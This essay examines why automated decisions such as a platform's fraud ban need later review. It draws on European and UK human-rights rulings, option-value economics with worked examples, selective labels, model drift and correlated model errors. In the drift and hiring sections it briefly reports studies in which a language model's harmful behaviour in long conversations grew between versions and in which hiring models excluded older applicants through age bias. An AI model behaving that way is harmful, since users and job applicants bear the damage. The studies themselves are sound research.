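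The judges called automatic review after a set term an important safeguard, but noted that a right to apply immediately might suit prisoners better than a long wait. They also thought it desirable for the government to revise its published policy, which still described only the narrow grounds, but they didn't require it. A prisoner who read that policy without a lawyer could easily conclude that he had no chance of release. The government told the Court that 56 people were serving whole life sentences and that it had released none since *Vinter*. There was therefore no successful application to show that the system worked, and the Court declined to speculate about how efficiently it would operate. The lack of releases doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality, since all 56 had committed exceptionally serious crimes and the clarified law was recent.

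### When nobody can be sure that the danger has passed

Deployers may object that a review is pointless if nobody can tell whether the person is still a risk. The UK government made that argument about its register of sexual offenders. At the time, anyone sentenced to at least 30 months for a sexual offence had to report to the police for life, with no provision for review. They had to attend a police station in person within three days of changing their address and give detailed notice of foreign travel. If they failed to comply, they faced up to five years in prison.

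Two men challenged the lack of any review of lifetime registration as a sex offender. F had raped a six-year-old boy when he was eleven, and Thompson had indecently assaulted his daughter. The only question was whether the law could deny everyone on the register the chance to show that they were now safe, so neither man had to prove that he was. In *R (on the application of F (by his litigation friend F))* (2010), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that lifetime registration without any review interfered disproportionately with private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

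The government's lawyer argued that a serious sexual offender might always have a latent tendency to reoffend, or at least that nobody could identify those who did not. His main evidence was a study of 419 offenders released from prison in 1979. Over the next 21 years, 103 of them were reconvicted of sexual offences, including 19 whose first new offence came at least ten years after release. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment, acknowledged that convictions understate offending. But about 75% of the offenders were not reconvicted of a sexual offence, and the study did not show whether anyone could have identified the safer offenders in advance.

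Those figures also suggest that the passage of time provides evidence. About 25% of the group were reconvicted within 21 years of release. Of the 335 who reached ten years without a reconviction, 19, or about 6%, were reconvicted in the remaining eleven years. Part of that fall reflects the shorter period, and the calculation ignores deaths and undetected crimes. Even so, a tribunal reviewing a case after ten years would know whether the person had been reconvicted since release, which the sentencing judge could not have known.

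Neither side had proved whether reliable assessment was possible, but the UK Supreme Court held that the precautionary principle, which favours protective action under uncertainty, could not justify registration for life without review. It reasoned that authorities already assessed the risk that sexual offenders posed, for instance when the Parole Board decided whether to release them or end their supervision. Most of the foreign registers described to the Court allowed reviews, so the task did not seem impracticable. Some 24,000 people were then subject to the reporting rules, and requiring reports from those who could show that they no longer posed a significant risk would achieve nothing and waste police time.

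Parliament could deal with the remaining uncertainty by setting a high standard for success. The lower court had said that Parliament could also limit how soon and how often people applied, which answered the government's worry about cost. Doubt about who is dangerous can justify requiring strong proof from an applicant, but not refusing to consider it. Lord Rodger said that Parliament was entitled to take the precaution of registering even young offenders indefinitely, but that this made it more important to have a way to end the requirement later.

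The decision also shows how narrow the defect can be. Lord Rodger thought the reporting requirements proportionate in themselves, given the harm they were meant to prevent. The government had to provide a way to find out who no longer belonged on the register, but it did not have to abandon the requirements or remove either man.

### Records that nobody has to delete

Cases about police databases are closer to that of the driver's fraud flag, because the measure is only an entry in a file. Fergus Gaughran received a fine and a twelve-month driving ban after a positive breath test in Northern Ireland, according to Irish Legal News' *PSNI’s indefinite retention of personal data breached rights of man*. His conviction became spent in 2013, meaning that for most purposes he no longer had to disclose it, but the police kept his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely.

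In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping Gaughran's data indefinitely breached Article 8. When a state takes the most extensive power available, to keep data for ever, the decisive question is whether it has safeguards that work, not the length of storage alone. The police could delete the data only in exceptional circumstances, and Gaughran had no way to argue that his minor offence, his age or the time since his conviction made it unnecessary to keep them. The Court described the available review as "so narrow as to be almost hypothetical".

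The government argued that more data prevents more crime. The judges replied that this argument would justify storing information on the entire population and their deceased relatives. A deployer could use the same reasoning to keep every fraud flag and never delete one, because an old flag may always help to catch someone.

The Court has ruled differently on similar schemes depending on their safeguards. It rejected a complaint about indefinite storage in Germany, where the data came from serious or repeat offenders and the police had to check at least every ten years whether they still needed it. In a French case, it upheld an entry on a sexual offenders' register that could last thirty years, because the man could apply to have it deleted and challenge a refusal before a judge. It ruled against another French scheme, which had a forty-year limit that was indefinite in practice, covered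 even minor offences and gave the applicant no way to request deletion.

*Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) concerned a man who had campaigned for peace since 1948 and had no convictions. He had attended demonstrations organised by a violent protest group, and the police recorded him in an "Extremism database". No rule set a maximum period for keeping the entries, so Catt depended entirely on the police to apply flexible guidelines diligently. The European Court of Human Rights held that such a system must have safeguards that allow the data to be deleted once keeping it becomes disproportionate.

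The government also said that it would be too difficult to review and delete all the entries on Catt because the database was not automated. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this because the official guidance had provided for review and deletion, and the police had deleted some of his data. It would be even harder for a company whose software searches millions of records every night to argue that it could not find old ones.

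### Putting off the next review

An institution can weaken reviews by holding them less often. The US Supreme Court considered this in two cases about parole, the early release of prisoners under supervision. The prisoners argued that longer gaps between hearings violated the US Constitution's ban on increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it.

In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995), the state had replaced yearly parole hearings with gaps of up to three years for some prisoners who had killed more than once. The parole board could use the longer gap only if it found that release was not reasonably likely in the meantime. The Court upheld the change because it considered the risk of longer imprisonment too speculative. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), Georgia had lengthened the gap from three years to eight for prisoners serving life sentences. The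 Court again refused to strike down the rule on its face, partly because the board could hold an earlier review if circumstances changed or new information emerged. The prisoner could still try to show that, in practice, the rule created a significant risk of longer imprisonment.

These cases do not establish a right to parole hearings, and they set a low standard for how often a board must hold them. They are more useful for showing what made a long gap between hearings tolerable. California's board had to make a finding about the individual before postponing a hearing, and Georgia's board could bring a hearing forward. But an early review works only if someone notices new information and tells the board, so a prisoner with no lawyer or visitors may have to wait all eight years.

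### Features of an adequate review

No single rule contains every safeguard, and *Hutchinson* shows that courts will sometimes accept a review without a fixed date. Applied to the driver's ban and fraud flag, the main features would be these:

- The platform tells her when it closes the account when it will look again and what could change its decision. It does not leave her to discover the procedure two years later.
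- The review happens even if she does nothing, and she can also ask for one sooner if she has new evidence, such as the building's camera footage.
- The reviewer asks whether the platform still has a reason to ban her, using current information about her and its delivery system, instead of checking only that the 2024 score exceeded the threshold.
- She sees the three refunds that led to the closure and gets an answer to what she says about them.
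- The reviewer did not make the original decision, has no stake in defending it, and can reopen the account and remove the flag without asking the fraud team's permission.
- If the ban stays, the platform reviews it again after a reasonable interval, and sooner if something relevant changes.

A platform could technically meet the list's requirements by emailing her once a year to invite evidence, then rejecting everyone who submits it. The *Gaughran* judgment suggests a way to test for this. The review is not real if the platform cannot describe a realistic case in which it would end a ban.

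### From prison to a closed account

Losing an account is much less serious than losing one's liberty, so the rules on detention should not all carry over. A driver who loses an account, for example, does not need to see a judge within four days. But the Article 8 cases show that a measure can require a real possibility of review even if it confines no one. Gaughran could live and travel as he liked while the police held his data. The law demands less speed and formality as measures become less severe, and the reviewer may not have to be a court.

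If the reason for a measure can disappear while the measure continues, someone has to check whether the reason still holds, or the measure will eventually apply to people for no reason. This argument doesn't depend on detention, so it applies to a fraud ban as much as to a hospital order. It is weaker for a one-off decision, such as a refused job application.

How far the person can avoid the measure also matters. A driver banned by one platform may be able to work for another, whereas a prisoner can't choose a different prison system. A company also has an interest in deciding whom it works with. Both points are fair when the ban affects only one platform in a city with several, but they weaken once other companies rely on the same finding. In the sexual offenders case, Lord Phillips considered registration a much more serious interference when third parties learned about it. The driver's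 flag exists to inform third parties, so the case for reviewing it is stronger than the case for reviewing the ban that produced it.

The Convention binds states and gives the driver no direct legal claim against a private platform. It is less clear whether it binds companies that do the state's work. Under the UK's Human Rights Act, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Hutchinson*, a "public authority" includes any person with some functions of a public nature. A contractor whose software decides benefit claims for a government agency might therefore have to respect Convention rights, while a delivery company closing a driver's account generally would not.

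Private deployers also have less incentive than states to review their decisions voluntarily. A government pays for every unnecessary day someone spends in prison, and needless registration takes up police time, so the state has some reason to look for people it could release or remove from a register. For a platform with plenty of other drivers, keeping a driver's account closed costs almost nothing.

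The European Court of Human Rights requires faster judicial review of a detention when the original order did not come from a court. In one such case, it found that 16 days was too long to review a prosecutor's order. This rule would apply more strongly to the driver than to most prisoners, because someone independent should review a decision sooner when it was made with less care, and nobody, not even a prosecutor, had considered the driver's case.

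## The value of being able to change a decision later

Human rights courts require reviews because a measure can outlast the reason for it. Economists argue separately that when people have to choose before they know enough, being able to change the choice later has a value of its own, called option value. For some automated decisions, a deployer can estimate this value with simple arithmetic.

### Forests, roads and factories

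The argument for keeping decisions reversible began with land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or keep it for recreation. Authorities who preserve the forest can still log it later, but they cannot get it back once it is logged. When they are unsure what the forest is worth and expect to learn more, they should count the loss of that choice against logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

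Firms face the same problem. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the premise that, in most business investment, the firm cannot get its money back but can usually wait for news about prices and costs before spending. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait for that news, and Avinash Dixit and Pindyck counted this loss as part of the factory's cost in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

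The argument has four premises: the decision may be wrong, information will arrive that helps to show whether it is, acting now closes off the choice, and waiting would not do too much harm. The OECD defines option value as the value of the information gained by delaying, so a delay that brings no information has no option value. In the case of F and Thompson, the UK government argued that nobody could identify the sexual offenders who had become safe, in effect denying that useful information would arrive.

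Waiting alone doesn't always bring new information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the original argument assumed "independent learning", in which the authorities find out the forest's value whether or not they develop it. A platform that has suspended a driver may have to look for evidence. If the building's camera overwrites its footage after 30 days and nobody asks for a copy, the platform will have less evidence available after a month's wait than it did at the start.

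### Closing an account now or after a review

Suppose that a platform's fraud flag is right nine times in ten. Closing a fraudster's account for good is worth 100 points, counting the effects on everyone except the fraudster. Closing an honest driver's account for good is worth −600, and leaving an account alone is worth zero. Closing now is therefore worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

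A platform that compared only closing the account with doing nothing would close it. But it could also suspend the account for a month while someone investigates. The delay and the investigation cost 15, whatever the investigator finds, and an honest driver loses another 40 from a month without work. If the investigator always discovers the truth, the platform closes the fraudsters' accounts and reopens the others. This plan is worth

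0.9 × 100 − 15 − 0.1 × 40 = 71.

| Plan | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the account alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close it for good now | 100 | −600 | 30 |
| Suspend it, find the truth, then close or reopen it | 85 | −55 | 71 |
| Suspend it, learn nothing, then close it | 85 | −615 | 15 |

At first, an honest driver would notice no difference between closure and suspension, because she can't log in either way. The whole 41-point gain comes from the platform reviewing the account later and acting on what it finds. If the platform "permanently" closed the account but reliably reviewed it a month later, the result would be the same.

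### Two measures of what waiting is worth

The 41 points would be the value of waiting under Dixit and Pindyck's method. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines this value as the value of the best plan when the decision-maker can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. Here that is 71 − 30 = 41.

The environmental economists measured a different quantity, quasi-option value. It is the gain from keeping the choice open with learning, minus the gain from keeping it open without learning. To find the second figure, suppose the platform suspends the account and pays for an investigation that finds nothing. After a month it would still close the account, because closing would still be the better choice. It would have paid 15 to end up where it started, so the plan is worth 30 − 15 = 15. (The 40 is not charged separately here, because the 600 for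 a wrongful closure already includes the first month without work.) The quasi-option value is therefore 71 − 15 = 56.

Traeger's notation helps to show where the 56 comes from. Let *θ* be the truth about the driver, *x* the platform's choice after a month between closing and reopening, *u*₁ the cost of the delay and *u*₂(*x*, *θ*) the result of that choice. Writing E for the average over the possible truths, and taking each maximum over *x*, suspension is worth

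- with learning: *u*₁ + E[max *u*₂(*x*, *θ*)] = −15 + 86 = 71
- without learning: *u*₁ + max E[*u*₂(*x*, *θ*)] = −15 + 30 = 15

The two lines differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. A platform that learns the truth can choose the best action for each driver instead of treating them all alike, as it must if it learns nothing. Choosing separately can't be worse on average, so quasi-option value is never negative.

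Subtracting one line from the other cancels out the cost of the delay, so a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. In the example, closing the account at once is the better plan if the delay and investigation cost more than 56. If they cost 60, suspension would be worth 26 and the platform should close the account immediately, even though the information would still be worth 56.

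Fisher later argued that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof and split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponing without learning anything. Here the quasi-option value is 56 and the value of postponing without learning is −15, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 41. A deployer needs Dixit and Pindyck's value to decide whether to wait, and the quasi-option value to decide how much to spend on better investigations.

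### Poor reviews and long waits

Real investigators make mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer judges both fraudsters and honest drivers correctly with probability *q*, and that the platform follows the reviewer's verdict. Suspension is then worth

0.9 × 100*q* − 0.1 × [40*q* + 600(1 − *q*)] − 15 = 146*q* − 75.

| Reviewer | Value of suspending first | Quasi-option value | Gain over closing now |
|---|---|---|---|
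| Always right | 71 | 56 | 41 |
| Right 85% of the time | 49 | 34 | 19 |
| Right 70% of the time | 27 | 12 | −3 |
| Right 60% of the time | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Confirms every closure | 15 | 0 | −15 |

The review is worth its cost only if the reviewer is right at least 72% of the time. Below about 62%, it has no option value, because the original flag is still the better guide even when the reviewer clears someone, and a sensible platform would close the account anyway. If the platform followed the reviewer regardless, the formula would give a negative value.

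A reviewer who confirms every closure is right 90% of the time, because 90% of the flags are right, but this review adds no value. The reviewer who is right only 85% of the time adds 19 points per case. A deployer that monitors only its reviewers' accuracy could end up rewarding the ones who never change anything.

Like the invented agency's reviewer in the discussion of finality, the 85% reviewer makes more mistakes than the original process. The review is still worthwhile here because wrongly closing an account is six times as bad as leaving a fraudster's account open, but it would not be if the two mistakes were equally bad.

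Suspension also becomes less attractive the longer it lasts. If an honest driver loses 40 points for every month of suspension, and the platform learns the truth after *m* months, suspension is worth 75 − 4*m*. After about 11 months this falls below the 30 points from closing at once. By then an honest driver has lost 450 points waiting for the platform to clear her, and a suspension that long is not very different from a ban.

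With a perfect investigator and the original costs, suspending an account pending review is the best option if the flag is right between 39% and 97% of the time. Leaving the account alone is better if the flag is less reliable than that, and immediate closure is better if it is more reliable. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate model, only about 16% of closures were correct. A platform with flags that weak should not suspend every flagged account, even briefly.

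### What makes a loss irreversible

The example treats a wrongful closure as a permanent loss. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is permanent in one sense, because time moves only forwards. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. If that were enough to make a loss irreversible, the driver's first lost day at work would be as irreversible as the sale of her van, and irreversibility would be no use in deciding what to review.

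One alternative is to ask how much it would cost to restore what someone has lost. Irreversibility then becomes part of how serious a harm is. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but hardly calls for special precautions. Economists usually use the term more narrowly, to mean a sunk cost, which nobody can recover. The special problem here is that the person commits before information arrives that might have changed their mind. Even a moderate loss may then justify waiting if the information will come soon and cheaply.

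Sunstein also considers losses that money does not replace. People who mourn an extinct species don't think of it as a sum that someone could repay. A similar loss here might be a parent's year with a small child, lost because of a wrong risk score. Sunstein does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against other things all the time. But the possibility of such losses is a reason to be suspicious of the −600 in the example, which puts an honest driver's lost work, reputation and distress on the same scale as stolen parcels.

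With the other figures unchanged, suspension is better than immediate closure whenever the loss from a wrongful closure is more than 190, so the platform can choose without knowing the exact loss. One person might put it at 300 and another at 3,000, and they would still agree that the platform should investigate first, though they would disagree about how much it should spend on the investigation.

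The calculation also assumes that the platform will revise its decision if the evidence changes. In a 1989 environmental case that Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer warned that officials are less willing to abandon a project once they have built it, so a late environmental study may have little effect. A reviewer who has to overturn a colleague's completed fraud case may feel a similar reluctance. This is a practical reason to treat the first step as a suspension and make the final decision later.

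Being able to change a decision later can be dangerous. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not respond to the Sirens, and constitutions bind governments for similar reasons. A platform might refuse to let local managers reopen drivers' accounts because drivers could bribe or threaten the managers. This is a good reason to restrict who can change a decision, but the platform can still give that power to a separate review team.

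### When both choices do lasting harm

The authorities in the redwood example can wait safely by leaving the trees standing, but climate policy has no equally safe way to wait. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposite reasons for caution. A government might cut emissions now to avoid permanent environmental damage, or hold back from building pollution controls that could turn out to be a waste of money. Sunstein's phrase for the general problem is "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Saphores and Carr found no simple rule for this conflict when uncertainty about the environment is small, but concluded that emissions should fall immediately when it is large enough.

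Suspending a driver isn't a neutral way to wait either. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes paying a premium to freeze the status quo while information comes in. For a driver with an open account, freezing the status quo would mean letting her keep working during the investigation. Suppose that a fraudster would do *L* points of damage in that month. Investigating while the account stays open is then worth

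0.9 × (100 − *L*) − 15 = 75 − 0.9*L*.

This is better than the 71 points from suspension if *L* is less than about 4.4. The platform may be able to keep the damage that low by giving her only low-value parcels, or by making customers confirm each delivery with a code. But a bank that sees scam victims' savings arriving in an account has good reason to block the account first, because criminals can move the money within hours and the victims may never recover it.

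When an agency suspects a problem with a benefit claim, checking before it stops the payments will often be the better way to keep its options open. If it keeps paying while it checks, it can recover at least some of the money later, although a family that has spent it in good faith may struggle to repay. If it stops paying and the suspicion is wrong, the family may lose its home, and an eviction is usually harder to correct than an overpayment.

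Decision-makers can wait before making a one-off decision. For example, an employer can hold a job open for another week while someone rereads the applications its software rejected.

### When better information makes flexibility less useful

The prospect of learning more makes it better to avoid or delay an irreversible step, which economists call the irreversibility effect. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the 1974 papers established this effect for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road, and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of investment. Many choices are matters of degree, however, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to change when a planner can choose any amount of development between none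 and all.

The best-known exceptions are in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980). One example is a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price early can lead the firm to buy more or fewer machines, depending on how easily workers can replace machines and how output grows with the size of the firm.

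Epstein's general condition concerns the rate at which the value of the best later choice rises with the first choice. This rate depends partly on what the decision-maker comes to believe. If it is a concave function of those later beliefs (its graph bends downwards), the best first choice is no larger with better information than without it. If it is convex (its graph bends upwards), the best first choice is no smaller. Whether this preserves flexibility depends on whether a larger or smaller first choice leaves more choices open.

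A simpler invented case involves a compensation fund. A platform has closed 100 drivers' accounts, 10 of them wrongly, and has promised to pay every wronged driver 600. If it will never find out which closures were wrong, it can keep its promise only by paying all 100 drivers, so it must set aside 60,000. If an investigation next month will identify the 10, it needs to set aside only 6,000 and can spend the other 54,000 today. Better information leads the platform to keep less money in reserve, which leaves it with less flexibility.

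Narain and colleagues think that exceptions to the irreversibility effect are less common than the earlier literature suggested. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold without it. When they changed one of the benefit functions in a numerical counterexample by the economists Freixas and Laffont, the effect returned. They identify two real exceptions, which they consider special cases that are probably not important in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another, but holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

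Closing a single account is nearly all-or-nothing, so the original result applies fairly well. The exceptions matter more when a deployer chooses an amount, such as how much money to withhold from suspected fraudsters or how many reviewers to hire. In those cases, more flexibility may not be better.

### Learning by trying

Even if an investigator can't establish whether a driver stole three parcels in 2024, the platform can still learn something by letting her work again. Listokin (2008) similarly argues in *Learning Through Policy Variation* that when officials can reverse a law or regulation, they should sometimes try one that looks worse on average but has a small chance of doing very well.

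In Listokin's example, an existing policy brings benefits of $50 a year. A new policy costs $20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of bringing $120 a year, but otherwise brings nothing, so its average benefit is only $24 a year. Officials who try it can keep it if it works and return to the old policy after a year if it doesn't. Discounting future benefits at 10% a year, Listokin values this plan at about $586, compared with $500 for never trying the new policy.

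The gain disappears if learning is slow. When the new policy takes four years to evaluate, trying it is worth about $495, slightly less than leaving things alone. The gain also disappears if officials can't reverse their decision. Listokin considers another new policy with a 60% chance of success, whose true value will become known next year even if nobody adopts it. If adopting it is irreversible, acting now is worth $700 and waiting a year about $874. If officials can instead change the policy, but only every four years, adopting it at once is worth about $837 and waiting about $775, so choosing the policy with the better average is again sensible.

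Reopening a closed account can be an experiment of this kind, with small losses if it fails. Suppose that a banned driver has a 30% chance of being honest. An honest driver would bring the platform 20 points a month for two years, or 480 in total, while a thief would lose it 60 points a month until caught. In the first month, the platform expects to lose 36 points by letting the driver back. But if it can catch a thief within a month, the expected value of the whole trial is 0.3 × 480 − 0.7 × 60 = 102 points. If catching a thief takes six months, the platform should expect to lose 108 points. A platform that has improved its delivery checks since the ban might therefore have good reason to give a trial to drivers it was right to exclude before.

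A platform learns much less from keeping a driver's account closed than from reopening it, because a driver who can't deliver parcels can't show that she would deliver them honestly. This matters when a deployer defends a harsh rule as an experiment. The deployer may learn from a trial that lets people in, but it needs other evidence to learn whether it was right to keep them out.

Listokin also recommends sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a fixed date, so that legislators have to act to keep it rather than to end it. The six-year limit on a Cifas marker has a similar effect, although six years is a long time for a mistaken marker to remain.

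*On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation* considers US financial rules that an agency adopts provisionally and can later withdraw. Agencies gain information from such rules, but sceptical judges have arguably discouraged them from counting it as a benefit. The article finds no principled basis for dismissing this benefit.

### Who holds the option and who pays for it

In financial markets, an investor normally pays for an option and then decides whether to use it. When a platform suspends an honest driver's account, the platform decides what happens next, but the driver bears most of the burden of waiting. Sunstein similarly argues that in environmental policy, the burden of keeping a choice open may fall mainly on the people least able to bear it.

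The closure example doesn't show this because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose the platform and its customers receive all 100 points from closing a fraudster's account, and the platform loses the 15 points for the delay and investigation. Of the 600 points lost in a wrongful closure, the driver loses 570 and the platform, which loses a good worker, loses 30. In a month's wrongful suspension, the driver loses 38 points and the platform loses 2.

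| | Close now | Suspend and investigate | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and its customers | 87 | 74.8 | −12.2 |
| Honest drivers | −57 | −3.8 | +53.2 |
| Everyone together | 30 | 71 | +41 |

Waiting is clearly better overall, but it leaves the platform about 12 points worse off per case. A platform that considers only itself and its customers will close the account immediately, even if its managers understand option value.

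If a law only requires the platform to suspend accounts before closing them, the platform has a new reason to delay. It loses only 0.2 points on average for each extra month of suspension, because one suspended driver in ten is honest and the platform loses 2 points when she is. It could easily save more than that by employing fewer investigators and letting the queue grow, while an honest driver loses 38 points every month she is suspended. Temporary measures can be serious in themselves, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber for conduct that included temporary deactivations.

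Making the platform compensate honest drivers in full would solve both problems in theory. It would then bear the full 600 for a wrongful closure and 40 for each month of wrongful suspension, so it would gain by investigating, and by doing so quickly. Actual compensation can be far lower. The landlord with the mistaken Virgin Money marker, for example, received £250. The platform also has to pay only for mistakes that are discovered, and few will be if it closes accounts permanently and never reviews them.

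## How errors in automated decisions persist and spread

Organizations that never look for their mistakes will find few of them, whether they use software or human caseworkers. Whether automated decisions need later review more than human ones depends on how the software's errors arise, how long they last and how many people each one affects.

### Refusals that leave no evidence

A lender finds out that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but it doesn't find out when it has refused someone who would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the deployer sees the outcome (the label) only for people it accepted.

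Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender's model approves 600 of them.

| | Would repay | Would default | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 approved | 540 | 60 | Every outcome |
| 400 refused | 240 | 160 | Nothing |

The lender sees that 90% of its 600 borrowers repay. The model was right about 700 of the 1,000 applicants, or 70%, but the lender can't calculate that figure because it doesn't know which of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. From its records, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if all of them would have repaid, to 94%, if none would.

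Retraining can preserve the error. If the model refused every applicant who had recently moved to the country, the next version will learn from 600 borrowers, none of them newcomers. The lender could approve 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random. About 16 would default, but about 24 would repay, which would show that many refusals were wrong.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), they showed that outcomes produced by past human decisions limit what anyone can learn about alternative decisions. Medical researchers had long studied a related problem, since doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test. Bail is another common example, because a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only if a judge releases them, as *Robust Design and Evaluation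 of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. Comparing jailed defendants with released ones who have similar records may not solve this, because the judge may have noticed something the records omit.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied the problem in 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone. The researchers built two screening models and compared the applicants each would have interviewed with those the recruiters chose. A conventional model selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting the job. The other model also gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were more uncertain, so that the company would learn about types of applicant it had rarely interviewed.

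| Who selects | Interviewees who get the job | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that values uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the models are estimates, since the company had never interviewed most of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues made the estimates by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those without interviews. This works only if recruiters did not spot good candidates using information missing from the data. To check, the researchers compared stricter and more lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Applicants chosen by the stricter recruiters did no better in interviews, so these recruiters don't seem to have had any special insight. However, the study defines a good applicant as one the company would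 hire, so its measure of quality includes any bias in the company's final hiring decisions.

Human recruiters face selective labels too, but their inconsistency helps reveal errors. A lenient recruiter interviews some people whom a strict one would have rejected, and the company finds out how they do. A single model with a fixed threshold produces no such evidence, so the deployer has to create it deliberately. An earlier version of the study by Li and colleagues found that, in simulations, models designed to select applicants whose quality was uncertain also learned more effectively when applicant quality changed over time.

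### Models that age and models that change

Drift is a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods. Without retraining, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained detectors scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher but still got worse. Fraud also became slightly rarer during the steepest fall, which makes it harder to detect, so outdated training data may not explain the whole decline.

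Drift is much faster in some fields than in others. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) compared a loan model trained on 2008 data with later applicants. By 2018 the paper's measure of accumulated change had reached 26.74, above the warning level of 20, while a second dataset showed little change. This was a stress test, since a real lender would probably have retrained its model long before then. The measure tracks only changes in the data, so the lender would still need outcomes to know how many decisions were wrong, and because of selective labels it would have them only for approved borrowers.

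A deployer that rents a language model has the further problem that the provider can change it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model. The deployer may see the same model name throughout. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

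Even an openly announced new version can make very different decisions from the one before it. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. The share of 183 randomly drawn papers rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. In a smaller test, the gap between the two Opus versions was 79 points when both were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers.

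The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, so they differed in large part in how strict they were. A deployer that switched versions and kept the same pass mark could start rejecting most of the people it used to accept. Guo's comparison cannot show which version is right because the conference had not yet made its decisions.

If a fraud model was accurate in 2021 and poor by 2024, its wrong decisions will be concentrated among the people it judged after its accuracy fell and before the deployer replaced it, because drift doesn't by itself make earlier decisions wrong. The accounts it wrongly closed stay closed after the new model arrives.

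### One error in many places

Software that misreads a type of payslip repeats the error for everyone who has one, unlike a tired caseworker who misreads a single payslip. If several companies use that software, a person may face the same error at each one they apply to.

Using different models protects less against shared errors than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

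The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

Some applicants rejected by several hiring models may be unsuitable, while others may be rejected because the models share a bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate these two causes. They asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, and varied the names and graduation dates to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The models excluded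 5.6% of applicants before the final stages of training and 17.3% afterwards, mainly because they agreed more about qualifications. However, age bias also led the models to exclude more applicants over 40 (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%). Human employers also discriminate, but earlier research had found that the amount varied widely from firm to firm, so a rejected applicant had a better chance elsewhere.

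Shared models can benefit the people they favour. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone took it. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. But when firms shared a model, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

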